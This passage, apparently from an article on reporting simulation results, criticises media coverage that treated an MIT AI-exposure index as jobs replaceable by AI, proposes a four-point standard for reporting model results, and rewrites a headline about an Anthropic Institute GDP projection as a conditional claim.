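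The coverage below usually mistook exposed tasks for replaceable workers, though none of it reported the 11.7% as jobs already lost. Another Fortune article, *MIT report* (Smith, 2025), had a headline stating that AI "can already replace" nearly 12% of the workforce. OODA Loop's *MIT study finds AI can already replace 11.7% of U.S. workforce* used almost the same words, and Quartz wrote that AI "is able to replace" these workers. Quartz also called the simulation a survey, which suggests that researchers asked 151 million workers about their jobs.

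An invented company with 100 equally paid workers illustrates the difference. If AI can do all the work of 12 of them and none of the others', exposure is 12% and the company might manage without 12 people. If AI can do 12% of each person's work, exposure is still 12%, but AI can't completely replace anyone. The index alone doesn't distinguish these two cases or show whether using AI would be cheaper in either. PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce* has a similar headline, but its text explains that the tool measures exposure and doesn't forecast whether or when jobs will disappear.

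### A short reporting standard

A report of a simulation result should include four things:

1. The type of claim. A reader should know whether the result is conditional, a forecast or a claim about a policy.
2. The premises that decide the result, and where their values came from.
3. The tests that people have done, and any important test that nobody has done.
4. A result that would count against the model, with a date by which it could appear.

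Forecasters most often leave out the fourth, which also requires them to keep track of their premises after publication. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it. Most workshop participants thought that important news, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should trigger a review, since a fixed schedule could be too slow when AI changes quickly.

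Some premises are too dangerous to publish in full. A detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker, so participants suggested sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Anyone publishing the general findings should at least name who checked the details.

The Tom's Guide headline, rewritten to meet the standard, could become:

> This is a conditional result, not a forecast. It assumes that by the start of 2030 AI affects half of all tasks in the US economy, people use it for 60% of the work in those tasks, it more than doubles productivity there, and 90% of that use replaces workers. The modellers chose these values and give no probability that they will occur. Under these assumptions, GDP in the Anthropic Institute's model is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and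 34% higher in others. Changing how easily the economy adds capital moves the GDP gain between 21% and 43%, and can turn a rise in average wages into a fall. Nobody has yet tested the model against later data, and it leaves out any drop in spending caused by unemployment. If these assumptions about AI come true but GDP grows by less than 25% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, the model's equations are probably wrong.

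The last figure leaves some margin, since GDP grows by about 30% over that period even in the paper's slowest version of the scenario. A headline has much less space but can still include the condition: "US economy could be 32% larger in 2030 if AI does nearly a third of all work."
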